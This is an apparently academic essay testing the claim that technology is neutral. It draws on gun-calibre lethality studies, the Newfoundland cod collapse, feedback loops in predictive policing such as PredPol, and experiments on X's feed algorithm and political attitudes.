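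Braga and Cook found no statistically significant link between a gun's calibre and the motive for the attack, or between calibre and signs of the attacker's determination, such as more shots, more wounds, or wounds to the head. If determined killers chose bigger guns, calibre should be linked to those signs. But after adjusting for the victim's characteristics and the place, the odds of dying (deaths divided by survivals) were 2.3 times as high with medium-calibre guns, and 4.5 times as high with large-calibre guns, as with small-calibre ones. Braga and Cook estimated that if every attacker had carried a small-calibre gun and all else had stayed the same, 39.5 per cent fewer victims would have died.

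That percentage is less certain than the direction of the effect. Without the adjustment, their counts give odds ratios of only about 1.5 and 3.0. A sample of this size could also easily miss a moderate link between calibre and determination. Large-calibre shootings more often involved wounds to the head or neck, although chance could explain the difference. Braga and Cook acknowledge that shooters did not get their guns at random, so some unmeasured difference in skill or resolve may remain. But to explain the effect, that difference would have to be large and yet barely change where or how often people were shot.

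The evidence counts heavily against the slogan's prediction. It does not count against the user thesis, the claim that a technology does harm on balance only through its users' vices or ignorance, because a man who shoots another in a quarrel has a vicious preference whatever the caliber of his gun. But it does cast doubt on inferring intentions from results. Braga and Cook point out that criminal law treats a fatal shooting as a much more serious crime than a nonfatal one, as if the death showed how much the shooter wanted to kill. If they are right, two equally angry men can face very different sentences partly because of what they happened to be carrying.

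### Does a gun change the person holding it?

Verbeek thinks a gun is more than a means of carrying out its holder's wishes. In a passage Miller quotes, he writes that it "constitutes the person holding the gun as a potential gunman" and the other person as a potential victim. He thinks agency belongs to the person and the gun together, but he does not excuse the shooter.

The word "potential" makes this claim hard to use. Anyone holding a loaded gun can shoot, so in one sense every holder is a potential gunman, including one who would never consider shooting. The claim is relevant to intentions only if holding the gun makes people more willing to shoot. Miller compares two conflicting accounts from very different settings. Miller, whose rifle felt like a broomstick, carried it for about three years in a non-combat post. Geoffrey Canada, the man who felt like a superhero, was a teenager in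 the South Bronx, and he wrote that he knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later if he kept carrying the gun.

These two reports conflict less than Miller suggests. A soldier in a non-combat post has nobody to point his rifle at, while Canada met plenty of people he could have pointed his gun at. A gun might change what its holder wants on the street but leave him bored in a non-combat post. But Canada could not know how he would have felt on the same streets without the gun. An experiment can provide that comparison by giving a weapon to some people and not to others.

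The best-known experiments tested whether the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive, which is a slightly different question. In 1967 the psychologists Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage had male students receive electric shocks from a partner, then let them give shocks in return. Students the partner had provoked gave more shocks when a shotgun and a revolver lay nearby. Psychologists call this the weapons effect.

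The claim that seeing a weapon makes people more aggressive has a poor record. *The Weapons Priming Effect, Pt. 2* (2016), a blog post on the early studies, lists three failed replications from 1971 and 1972. It also examines a 1990 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies. Half of the groups in that analysis had about 11 people or fewer, and the average effect of weapons on aggressive behaviour was 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

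A team led by the psychologist Arlin James Benjamin later pooled 78 studies with 7,668 participants in *Effects of Weapons on Aggressive Thoughts, Angry Feelings, Hostile Appraisals*. Retraction Watch's *Prominent video game-violence researcher loses another paper to retraction* (2018) reports that an outside researcher, Joseph Hilgard, then found an error in the data. Benjamin had miscoded some variables. After the correction, weapons still seemed to make people think more aggressively and judge others as more hostile, but he could no longer say with confidence that they made people behave more aggressively. Pictures of weapons also had a larger average effect than real weapons, which he could not easily explain.

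Even the finding about thoughts rests on a narrow base. In *Postscript to the Preceding* (2024), Benjamin wrote that nearly all of the experiments on it came from a very small circle of researchers, including himself, who used strikingly similar methods. The only successful outside replication he knew of and trusted was a master's thesis that he believed had never been published. Other researchers are more confident. *The Weapons Effect*, a chapter summary on the Annenberg Public Policy Center's website, answers "yes" to the question of whether simply seeing a weapon can increase aggression, which is too strong for behaviour given the correction.

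A trial with the City of London Police comes closer to Verbeek's claim, because its subjects carried a weapon at work. *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, by Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, compared shifts on which some officers carried Tasers with shifts on which none did. Officers with a Taser used force 48 per cent more often than officers on shifts without Tasers, and officers without one who worked alongside them used force 19 per cent more often. Yet the University of Cambridge reported that officers drew a Taser only nine times during the study and fired it twice.

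The Police Federation, which represents officers, objected that this was a small force with unusual duties and that the study covered fewer than 6,000 incidents in a year, according to PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*. A bigger problem here is that the trial cannot show whose behaviour changed first. Officers may have become more forceful, or members of the public may have become more hostile when they saw the Taser. Assaults on officers rose from three to six, though a rise that small could be chance. The second explanation fits *Possessing potential weapons (still) heightens anger perception* (Moser, Ellk and colleagues, 2025), an experiment which found that people see someone holding an everyday object that could kill as angrier and more unpleasant, whatever the holder feels.

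Some laboratory studies examine how a weapon affects the person holding it. *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns* (Witt, Parnes and Tenhundfeld, 2020) repeated an earlier experiment with a larger sample. Holding a gun affected how fast and how accurately people judged whether someone else had one, but it did not produce the general bias toward seeing guns that the original experiment had reported. In *Subjective affective experience under threat is shaped by environmental affordances*, participants who faced a threat and chose to fight rated themselves angrier when they had a weapon (5.2, versus 3.7 without one). Participants who made other choices showed no such difference. This result does not show whether the weapon made participants angrier or whether angrier participants were the ones who used it to fight.

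So a gun may change its holder, at least in some situations, but the experiments have not established that it makes him want to do harm. A gun's effect on the result of an attack is much better established.

### Decent people with better boats

The gun is in some ways an easy case for defenders of the user thesis, because they can always point to an attacker. Morrow argued against the thesis with cases where nobody wants anything bad. He starts from the idea that an invention makes some goal easier to reach, in that it takes less money, time or discomfort. The internet, for example, makes it emotionally easier to move away from one's family and to say hurtful things to strangers. When an action becomes easier compared with the alternatives, people do more of it. This is harmless when Iris takes the train to Broadway, but it can be disastrous when the people doing more of something all draw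 on the same supply.

Morrow's main example is fishing, which he discusses in general terms. Emptying a large fishery is hard with traditional gear and easy with industrial gear. The cod fishery off Newfoundland is a specific case. For centuries crews caught cod with hooks, lines and traps, and annual catches of the northern stock stayed below about 300,000 tonnes. In the 1950s factory trawlers arrived, large ships that dragged huge nets, froze the fish on board and could stay at sea for weeks. The catch reached about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to well under 200,000 within a decade. In July 1992 the Canadian government closed the fishery, which put some 30,000 people out of work. It announced the end of the moratorium in 2024.

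Better fishing gear can leave every boat worse off without anyone being greedy or stupid. Suppose ten boats share a fishing ground, and each can either keep to a sustainable share or overfish. The extra fish from overfishing sell for 5. With the old gear they cost 6 in labour and fuel to catch, so no boat overfishes. New gear cuts that cost to 2, so overfishing now earns a boat 3. But each boat that overfishes also thins out the stock, which costs all ten boats 0.5 each. A boat that overfishes alone therefore gains 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If all ten do it, each gets 3 − (10 × 0.5) = −2, which leaves it 2 worse off than if none had overfished.

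| Boats overfishing | Result for each boat that overfishes | Result for each boat that doesn't | Total for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −10 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −18 |
| 10 | −2 | – | −20 |

Each skipper is 2.5 better off overfishing, whatever the others do. Even when nine boats are already overfishing and everybody is losing money, the tenth skipper loses 4.5 by holding back and only 2 by joining in. Economists call this a collective action problem, and this form of it a tragedy of the commons. The fleet cannot easily get out of it because the first boat to stop would bear the whole cost of stopping and recover only 0.5.

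The skippers can know all of this in advance, so ignorance does not explain the result. The argument fails because a person can knowingly bring about a bad effect without wanting anything bad. Each skipper knows that his extra catch leaves the fleet as a whole 2 worse off, but he wants to earn a living, and he would vote for a rule that stopped everyone, including himself.

The cod fishery was more complicated than the model. In 1977, Canada extended its control to 200 nautical miles from its coast and excluded most foreign trawlers. After that, the government set quotas for nearly all of the stock. Its scientists overestimated how many fish were left, partly because they relied on the trawlers' catch rates, which stayed high as the remaining cod gathered where the ships could find them. A defender of the user thesis can fairly attribute some of the collapse to ignorance. But ignorance no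 longer explains the quotas by the end of the 1980s, when the scientists cut their estimates sharply and ministers, with thousands of jobs at stake, did not cut the quota as far as the scientists advised.

### Television and the future

Morrow's second kind of case can arise with only one person. Most people value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it, often so much less that they end up worse off. An invention that makes an immediate pleasure cheaper or better can add to this harm without anyone intending it to.

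Suppose a woman can spend her evenings at home, which is worth 2 to her, or practise the guitar, which is worth 1 tonight and 8 later, once she can play. She is impatient and counts later benefits at a quarter of their value, so practice feels worth 1 + 2 = 3 and she practises. Then television raises the value of an evening at home to 4. She stops practising, although over her life practice would have given her 9 and television gives her 4. She was just as impatient before, but her impatience did her no harm until television arrived.

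Morrow applies the same reasoning to cheap, high-calorie food. He adds that the two problems can make each other worse. As more people stay home to watch television, community meetings become emptier and less rewarding, which gives everyone else another reason to stay home.

### Are these vices?

The user thesis still holds if the skippers and the television viewer have vicious preferences after all. One could say that the skippers are too selfish to sacrifice anything for the common good and that the viewer's impatience is a fault.

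Morrow replies that this sets the standard too high. He agrees that others may condemn someone who would never give up anything for the public good. But most moral theories let people favour their own families and projects to some extent, especially when a sacrifice would achieve almost nothing. Impatience may be foolish, but he does not think it is a moral failing. His reply works better for the last skipper to overfish than for the first. The tenth skipper seems blameless, because holding back would mean losing 2.5 to protect a stock that the other nine are destroying anyway. The first gains 2.5 by making nine neighbours who have all held back lose a total of 4.5, and it is not obvious that this is minimally decent. Morrow suggests in a footnote that within limits, as in competitive markets, people may prefer their own gain even when others lose more. If that is right, the user thesis fails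 even without a collective action problem, but this premise is more contentious than the one he needs for the tenth skipper.

His other reply is that it hardly matters whether we call these preferences vices, because almost everyone has them and nobody knows how to get rid of them. Blaming them for the harm is like blaming the harm from a poisonous insecticide on people's susceptibility to it. If the preferences are vices, the user thesis is true as worded, but Morrow's point is that it would then describe only how technology would work among people without vices.

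He also sketches a version of the model for people with mixed motives, whose consciences trouble them when they act badly. Suppose each of the ten skippers has a conscience that makes overfishing feel 1 worse. With the old gear, a skipper had two reasons to hold back, his conscience and the fact that the extra fish were not worth the fuel. With the new gear, he is 1.5 better off overfishing even after counting his conscience, which is as strong as before but no longer enough to stop him.

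A defender of neutrality can also blame the lack of rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that communities often manage shared resources well without private owners or orders from a distant government. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishermen had been fighting over the best spots. They agreed to list the fishing sites, draw lots for them each September, and move one site along each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. Cheating was easy to catch because the fisherman assigned to a site would be there to defend it.

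In the ten-boat example, a fine above 2.5 would stop the overfishing if the skippers were sure to be caught, and a fine above 5 would stop it if they were caught half the time. Appealing to rules is a better reply than appealing to vice, because it doesn't require the skippers to be unusually virtuous. With the right rules a trawler need not ruin a fishery, and part of the responsibility falls on whoever could have made those rules and did not. But this reply does not save the user thesis, which covers only preferences and ignorance. A village whose customs were good enough for hand lines may have no rule that can restrain a trawler, even if its people have become no worse and no less informed. Morrow himself notes that some inventions help people overcome collective action problems.

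Makers can also affect the result by choosing among designs. Morrow imagines an online service that gives information about political candidates. If it is hard to use, only well-funded interest groups will use it, but if it is easy, some ordinary voters will too, even though they care about politics the same amount in either case.

All of these results come from a model that holds people's preferences fixed. The skippers value money as they did before the new gear arrived, and the viewer is as impatient as she was. Only the incentives have changed, as with Iris's train.

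## Predictive policing: forecasts that produce their own evidence

Like Morrow's skippers, a police department that adopts crime forecasts keeps its aim of sending officers where crime is. But its belief about where crime is happening can change, because its own patrols supply part of the evidence.

In place-based forecasting, a program uses the police department's records of past incidents to estimate how much crime each small area of the city will have on the next shift. Commanders send patrols to the areas with the highest estimates. The officers record what they find there, and the program uses those records in its next estimates.

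PredPol, once the best-known American program, borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. It estimated an area's crime rate at time *t* as

μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate and the sum runs over past incidents at times *t*ᵢ. Each incident adds θ expected incidents to the forecast, and ω sets how fast that extra risk fades. If θ is 0.3, ten recorded burglaries add three expected burglaries to the forecast. The formula contains nothing about who lives in the area, and PredPol's founders called the system race-neutral, but the sum includes only incidents that someone recorded.

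### A simulation of Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested how much this matters in Oakland, California. Nobody has a complete count of the city's crimes, so they chose drug use, which the US government measures through a health survey. They applied the survey's 2011 results to an artificial population that matched Oakland's residents to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

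Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Its forecasts would have exposed Black residents to targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. This run included no feedback and only reproduced the old pattern. In a second run, they assumed police would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they fed the extra records back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares then rose increasingly above the rate elsewhere.

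The 20 per cent was an assumption, and The Markup (2021), which investigated PredPol, pointed out that the Oakland study used none of the company's actual predictions. PredPol raised a stronger objection in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, saying that it did not forecast drug crimes at all, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Oakland study is therefore a poor guide to what PredPol's customers were doing. But by giving that reason, PredPol came close to conceding the main point, that these forecasts go wrong when the police decide which crimes enter the records.

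### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a model simple enough to show where such a loop ends. In the model, a police department has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn represents the department's past records, with a red ball for each record from A and a black ball for each record from B.

1. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. It sends the officer to the district of that colour.
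2. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.
3. If he finds nothing, the urn stays as it was. Nobody records anything in the other district, whatever happens there.

Suppose a visit to either district has a 10 per cent chance of turning up a crime, but the urn starts with 60 records from A and 40 from B because police used to patrol A more. On any day, the chance of a new record from A is 0.6 × 10 = 6 per cent, and from B it is 0.4 × 10 = 4 per cent. New records therefore tend to arrive in the ratio of 60 to 40, so they appear to confirm the old ones.

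Chance can change the split. Ensign and colleagues use a known result about urns, under which A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the two starting counts. With 60 and 40 records, the draw averages 60 per cent and typically lands within about 5 points of that. With 6 and 4, the average is the same but the typical deviation is 15 points, and with one record each, every split is equally likely. Nothing pulls the share towards the correct 50 per cent. When crime rates are equal, the loop on average preserves the initial difference rather than enlarging it, and keeps adding evidence for it.

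Now let the rate be 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, so that B has 52.4 per cent of the crime.

| Patrols sent to B | Daily chance of a new record from A | Daily chance of a new record from B | B's share of new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 9.9% | 90.8% |

B's share of new records is always slightly higher than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols tends to rise until it reaches 100 per cent. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn ends there with probability 1, even if A had more records at the start.

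The proof does not establish how long this takes. Ignoring chance variation, a department that started with 50 records from each district and sent out one patrol a day would need about 180 years for B's share to reach 60 per cent. The loop runs faster when crime rates differ more, or when the program discards old records and each new one counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated such a case with the Oakland data, giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of being removed each day. The two areas with the most drug records started with 609 and 379 balls, and their estimated drug use was 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. By the end of 1,000 simulated days, essentially every patrol was going to the first area, which had 56.7 per cent of the two areas' estimated drug use.

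Whether this is a mistake depends on what the department wants. If it only wants to catch the most offenders, it should send every patrol to B, because each visit there is slightly more likely to catch one. Ensign and colleagues assume instead that patrols should be proportional to crime. That seems closer to what most residents would accept, because the alternative leaves A without patrols even though it has almost as much crime as B. In the example with equal rates, police catch the same number of offenders however they split their patrols, but they watch people in A 50% more than people in B, who behave no differently.

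### Weighting records by where police looked

The correction, which comes from survey statistics, is to divide each area's count by the chance of a visit. Suppose A and B both have crime rates of 10 per cent, and patrols go to A on 90 per cent of days and to B on the rest. In 1,000 days, 900 visits to A produce about 90 records and 100 visits to B produce about 10. The corrected counts are 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 for A and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 for B, which correctly shows that the rates are equal. If B's rate were 11 per cent, the corrected counts would be 100 and 110, also in the right ratio.

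Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by randomly discarding 90 per cent of the records from A and 10 per cent of those from B, which leaves about 9 from each. A department could filter its records this way without changing the forecasting program. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn settled near the true shares, while PredPol's algorithm fluctuated considerably around them.

The correction works only if police visits reveal crime at its true rate in both districts. If officers in A search every car and officers in B wave people through, A will yield more records per visit, and the weighting will treat the difference in searching as a difference in crime. The correction also can't help with a district that police never visit.

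A householder can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues conclude that such reports weaken the loop but cannot entirely remove it. That is accurate, but by their own formula the remaining distortion is smaller than the wording suggests. In the example with crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, if reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight, B ends up with 53.6 per cent of patrols, close to its 52.4 per cent of the crime. Even if reports carry only a tenth of the weight, B ends up with about 62 per cent of patrols rather than 100. With equal crime rates, any steady flow of reports eventually returns the split to half and half. The error is larger where crime rates differ more. If B had twice as much crime as A, equal weighting would give it 73 per cent of patrols instead of 67.

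These figures rest on the assumption that victims everywhere are equally likely to call the police. Lum and Isaac note that reporting varies with how much people trust the police. If residents of A reported half their burglaries and residents of B reported all of them, B would appear to have twice as many burglaries as A even if the two districts had the same number. Correcting for patrols would not reveal the error.

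### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general account of such cases. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, however good or bad the model is. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if

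θ* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ*)

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on a case *z*. In words, once θ* is in use, no other model would fit the resulting data better, so retraining returns the same model.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. As an illustration, suppose 60 per cent of a group would default if the bank forecast 50 per cent, and each extra point in the forecast raises the default rate by a fifth of a point because the bank charges more interest. If the bank forecasts 60 per cent, 62 per cent default. It updates its forecast to 62, and 62.4 per cent default. The process settles at 62.5 per cent, where the forecast is exactly right but has caused some of the defaults. The paper compares a stable point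 like this to an echo chamber, because the data that result from using the model never contradict it.

A stable model does not always have the smallest error. If the bank measures squared error, it gets a lower error by forecasting about 67 per cent, which drives defaults up to 63 per cent. That forecast is less accurate for the group, but it makes each borrower's outcome a little easier to guess. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable point can be worse than the best model by any amount.

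The urn fits this account if we treat A's share of patrols as a forecast of its share of new records. With equal crime rates, every split is stable, since sending 60 per cent of patrols to A produces 60 per cent of the records there. With rates of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the only stable splits are all A and all B, and even a few patrols to B start a drift away from all A. The bank's forecasts settle because each point of error causes only a fifth of a point of error in the next round. In the urn with equal rates, each extra point of patrols produces an extra point of records, so the error never shrinks. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point when the model's effect on the data is weak enough.

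A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it. Perdomo and colleagues note that patrols sent in response to a crime forecast may deter crime. If patrols in A prevent burglaries and fewer victims call the police, the next forecast for A should be lower.

### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which used a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers did not know which of the two had picked them. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from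 cars.

The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested were about the same on analyst days and algorithm days. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66 per cent of the arrests in these three groups on analyst days and 67 per cent on algorithm days. Total arrests across the divisions did not rise significantly on algorithm days.

Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled, from 33 to 61 in Foothill, from 34 to 57 in North Hollywood and from 102 to 208 in Southwest. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's better predictions, since the boxes it picked also had more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were lower in Foothill, at 8.5 per cent against 14.9, and about the same in the other two divisions. The explanation is reasonable, but the crime counts also come from police records. If patrols added any of those records, dividing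 arrests by recorded crime would hide some of the patrols' effect on arrests. The Black share of arrests inside the Southwest boxes rose from 70 to 76 per cent, which could easily be chance with numbers this small.

Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, were co-founders and directors of PredPol. The trial's design is a bigger limitation here than the conflict of interest. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions, so records made on an algorithm day could influence the maps for every later day of both kinds. Comparing the two kinds of day therefore cannot reveal a feedback loop that builds up over months. The trial also used crimes that victims mostly report, for which the urn model predicts the least trouble. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may be warranted if a department uses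 data on arrests, or on crimes that police choose whether to pursue. They add that the trial cannot show whether arrests were biased under both methods.

Whether the algorithm supports the neutrality claim depends on what it is compared with. It added no detectable ethnic disparity compared with an analyst, and Lum and Isaac grant that analysts using the same records have often sent patrols out unequally too. A defender of neutrality can fairly say a chief with a paper map and pins could create the same feedback loop. But the uncorrected program did much worse in simulation than one that weights its records, and its makers chose the uncorrected design. The department's aim is the same in all these cases, but its certainty about where crime occurs escalates. The user thesis still holds, because a department that mistakes its records for a map of crime is acting in ignorance, but the program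 helps keep it ignorant by producing records that match the forecast.

### What police use now, and what the law allows

Most of the systems in these studies are no longer in use. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Chicago has also retired its "heat list" of people it expected to be involved in violence. Lum and Isaac describe how the list led a police commander in 2013 to visit Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, and warn him not to commit further crimes.

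Some police departments still forecast crime. Police in Sarasota, Florida, began a pilot with university researchers in February 2026 to forecast crime and plan patrols, according to 24 Канал's *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, a Ukrainian article on police AI. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a think-tank review from July 2026, calls place-based prediction promising if departments check that it works. But police now often use AI to search camera footage, calls and case files for particular people. In January 2026, Britain announced a national centre for police AI, with £115 million over three years for new tools, and publicly promised to register the systems that forces use, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026).

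Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The European Commission's *Recital 42* page justifies the ban by the presumption of innocence, which requires judging people on what they have actually done. The ban has applied since February 2025 and became enforceable that August, but a year after it took effect no authority had announced any enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

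A list like Chicago's might fall under this ban, depending on what went into it. PredPol's maps would not, because the Commission's guidelines exclude forecasts about places unless someone uses the location data to profile a person, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The Act classes police risk assessments that do not rest solely on profiling as high-risk rather than banning them. The ban therefore leaves the feedback loop between patrols and records to other rules.

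American law has no equivalent national ban. According to a 404 Media investigation quoted on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page in September 2026, the US Border Patrol runs units that analyse people's financial activity and other data, then pass names to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Drug and cash smuggling rarely has a victim who calls the police, so if the units train their models on what these stops turn up, the data will cover only the drivers who were stopped.

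## Social media feeds: does ranking change what people want?

A social media feed creates a feedback loop much like the one between police patrols and crime records. The feed shows a reader some posts, the platform records which ones she clicks on, and those records help decide which posts she sees next. The police department's aim stayed the same, but a feed's loop could change what the reader wants, because its records are about her own tastes.

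Platforms answer that a feed only gives people what they want. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, argued in a 2021 essay subtitled "It Takes Two to Tango" that people's choices do much to shape what they see. On this view, a man whose feed is full of political insults has shown by his clicks that he wants them.

There is decent evidence on the platforms' side. Studies reviewed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. This suggests that many were already looking for these channels. Many people had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extremist videos step by step. The researcher Manoel Ribeiro, quoted in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical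 Content* (Brown, 2024), thinks that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than people typically watch on YouTube.

Still, the defence combines two claims: that a ranking matches what users want today, and that it didn't shape those wants. The first might be true even if users would have wanted something else under a different ranking.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

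Engagement means clicks, replies, viewing time and similar behaviour that a platform can record and predict. In April 2023, according to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's program estimated how likely a user was to respond to a tweet in each of ten ways, such as reposting it, replying, or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A simple program of this kind adds the estimates up into a score:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

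Here each *p* is the predicted chance of one kind of response, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives it. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A reader has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of replying, so the photo scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. She has a 2 per cent chance of liking a political insult and a 4 per cent chance of replying to it angrily, so the insult scores 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42 and ranks above the photo. If replies also had a weight of 1, the photo would score 0.11 and the insult 0.06, so the photo would rank higher. The platform's choice of weights changes the order even though the reader's habits stay the same.

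### What people click on and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement ranking matched what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order.

Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Compared with the latest tweets, tweets from the engagement ranking were more partisan (0.24), more hostile to the other political side (0.24), and expressed more anger (0.47). After reading them, users felt worse about the other side (0.17). Users rated the engagement ranking's tweets slightly higher overall (0.06) when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, but rated its political tweets lower (0.18).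 Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking.

"What people want" can mean what they say they want or what they click on, and platforms mostly rank by clicks, which are easier to record. A defender of the platforms could fairly argue that clicks are also better evidence than surveys, since someone who says he dislikes political insults but reads them every evening may be wrong about himself.

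Ranking by what users say they want is not clearly better for politics. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's tweets by stated preference, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and users felt no better about their opponents than they did with the engagement ranking.

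### From today's feed to tomorrow's wants

The survey covered a single moment, so it could not show whether the ranking changed what users wanted later. If the ranking shows someone posts about crime every day, she may come to think that crime matters more than schools. It can also introduce her to accounts that she then follows, and their posts will keep arriving whichever ranking she uses afterwards. And it can change what other people write. An author whose insults reach ten times as many readers as his jokes may write more insults, and then even a feed that shows the newest posts first will contain more of them. In all three cases the ranking helps produce the behaviour it predicts, as performative predictions do.

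### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best test of the first two routes is *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X (formerly Twitter) to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Some of the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed were switched to the algorithmic one, and some of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed were switched to the chronological one.

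The table gives the effects in standard deviations, each compared with similar users who stayed on their old feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
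| All policy and news attitudes together | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These changes are modest, but seven weeks is a short time. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

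Switching the algorithm off did not undo these effects, but nobody in the experiment switched it on for seven weeks and then off again. The people who switched it off had already been using it, many of them perhaps for years, and they did not become more liberal. The sample for this comparison was large enough that Gauthier and colleagues would very probably have noticed a reversal of 0.12.

They attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. X's algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations. Of the users who switched it on and shared their account names, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Even the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts.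 People who switched it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so they presumably kept seeing much of what it had introduced them to.

This explanation is plausible, but the asymmetry could also come from differences between the users. Those who had picked the chronological feed before the study had rejected the default, and people who want that much control may react differently to new material. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that unrecorded traits may contribute.

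X's algorithm in 2023 amplified conservative posts more than liberal ones, so a defender of neutrality cannot call it even-handed. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3 per cent more common. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) had already found a similar tilt under the previous owners. It used a control group of nearly two million daily users without personalised ranking, and found that the mainstream right gained more from the algorithm than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The tilt may not extend to everything on the site. Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) found that the algorithm showed users less news and may have made the news they did see more moderate.

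### Moving hostile posts up and down

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on how much people disliked the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did find one when they reordered posts themselves. In a ten-day experiment before the 2024 American election, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

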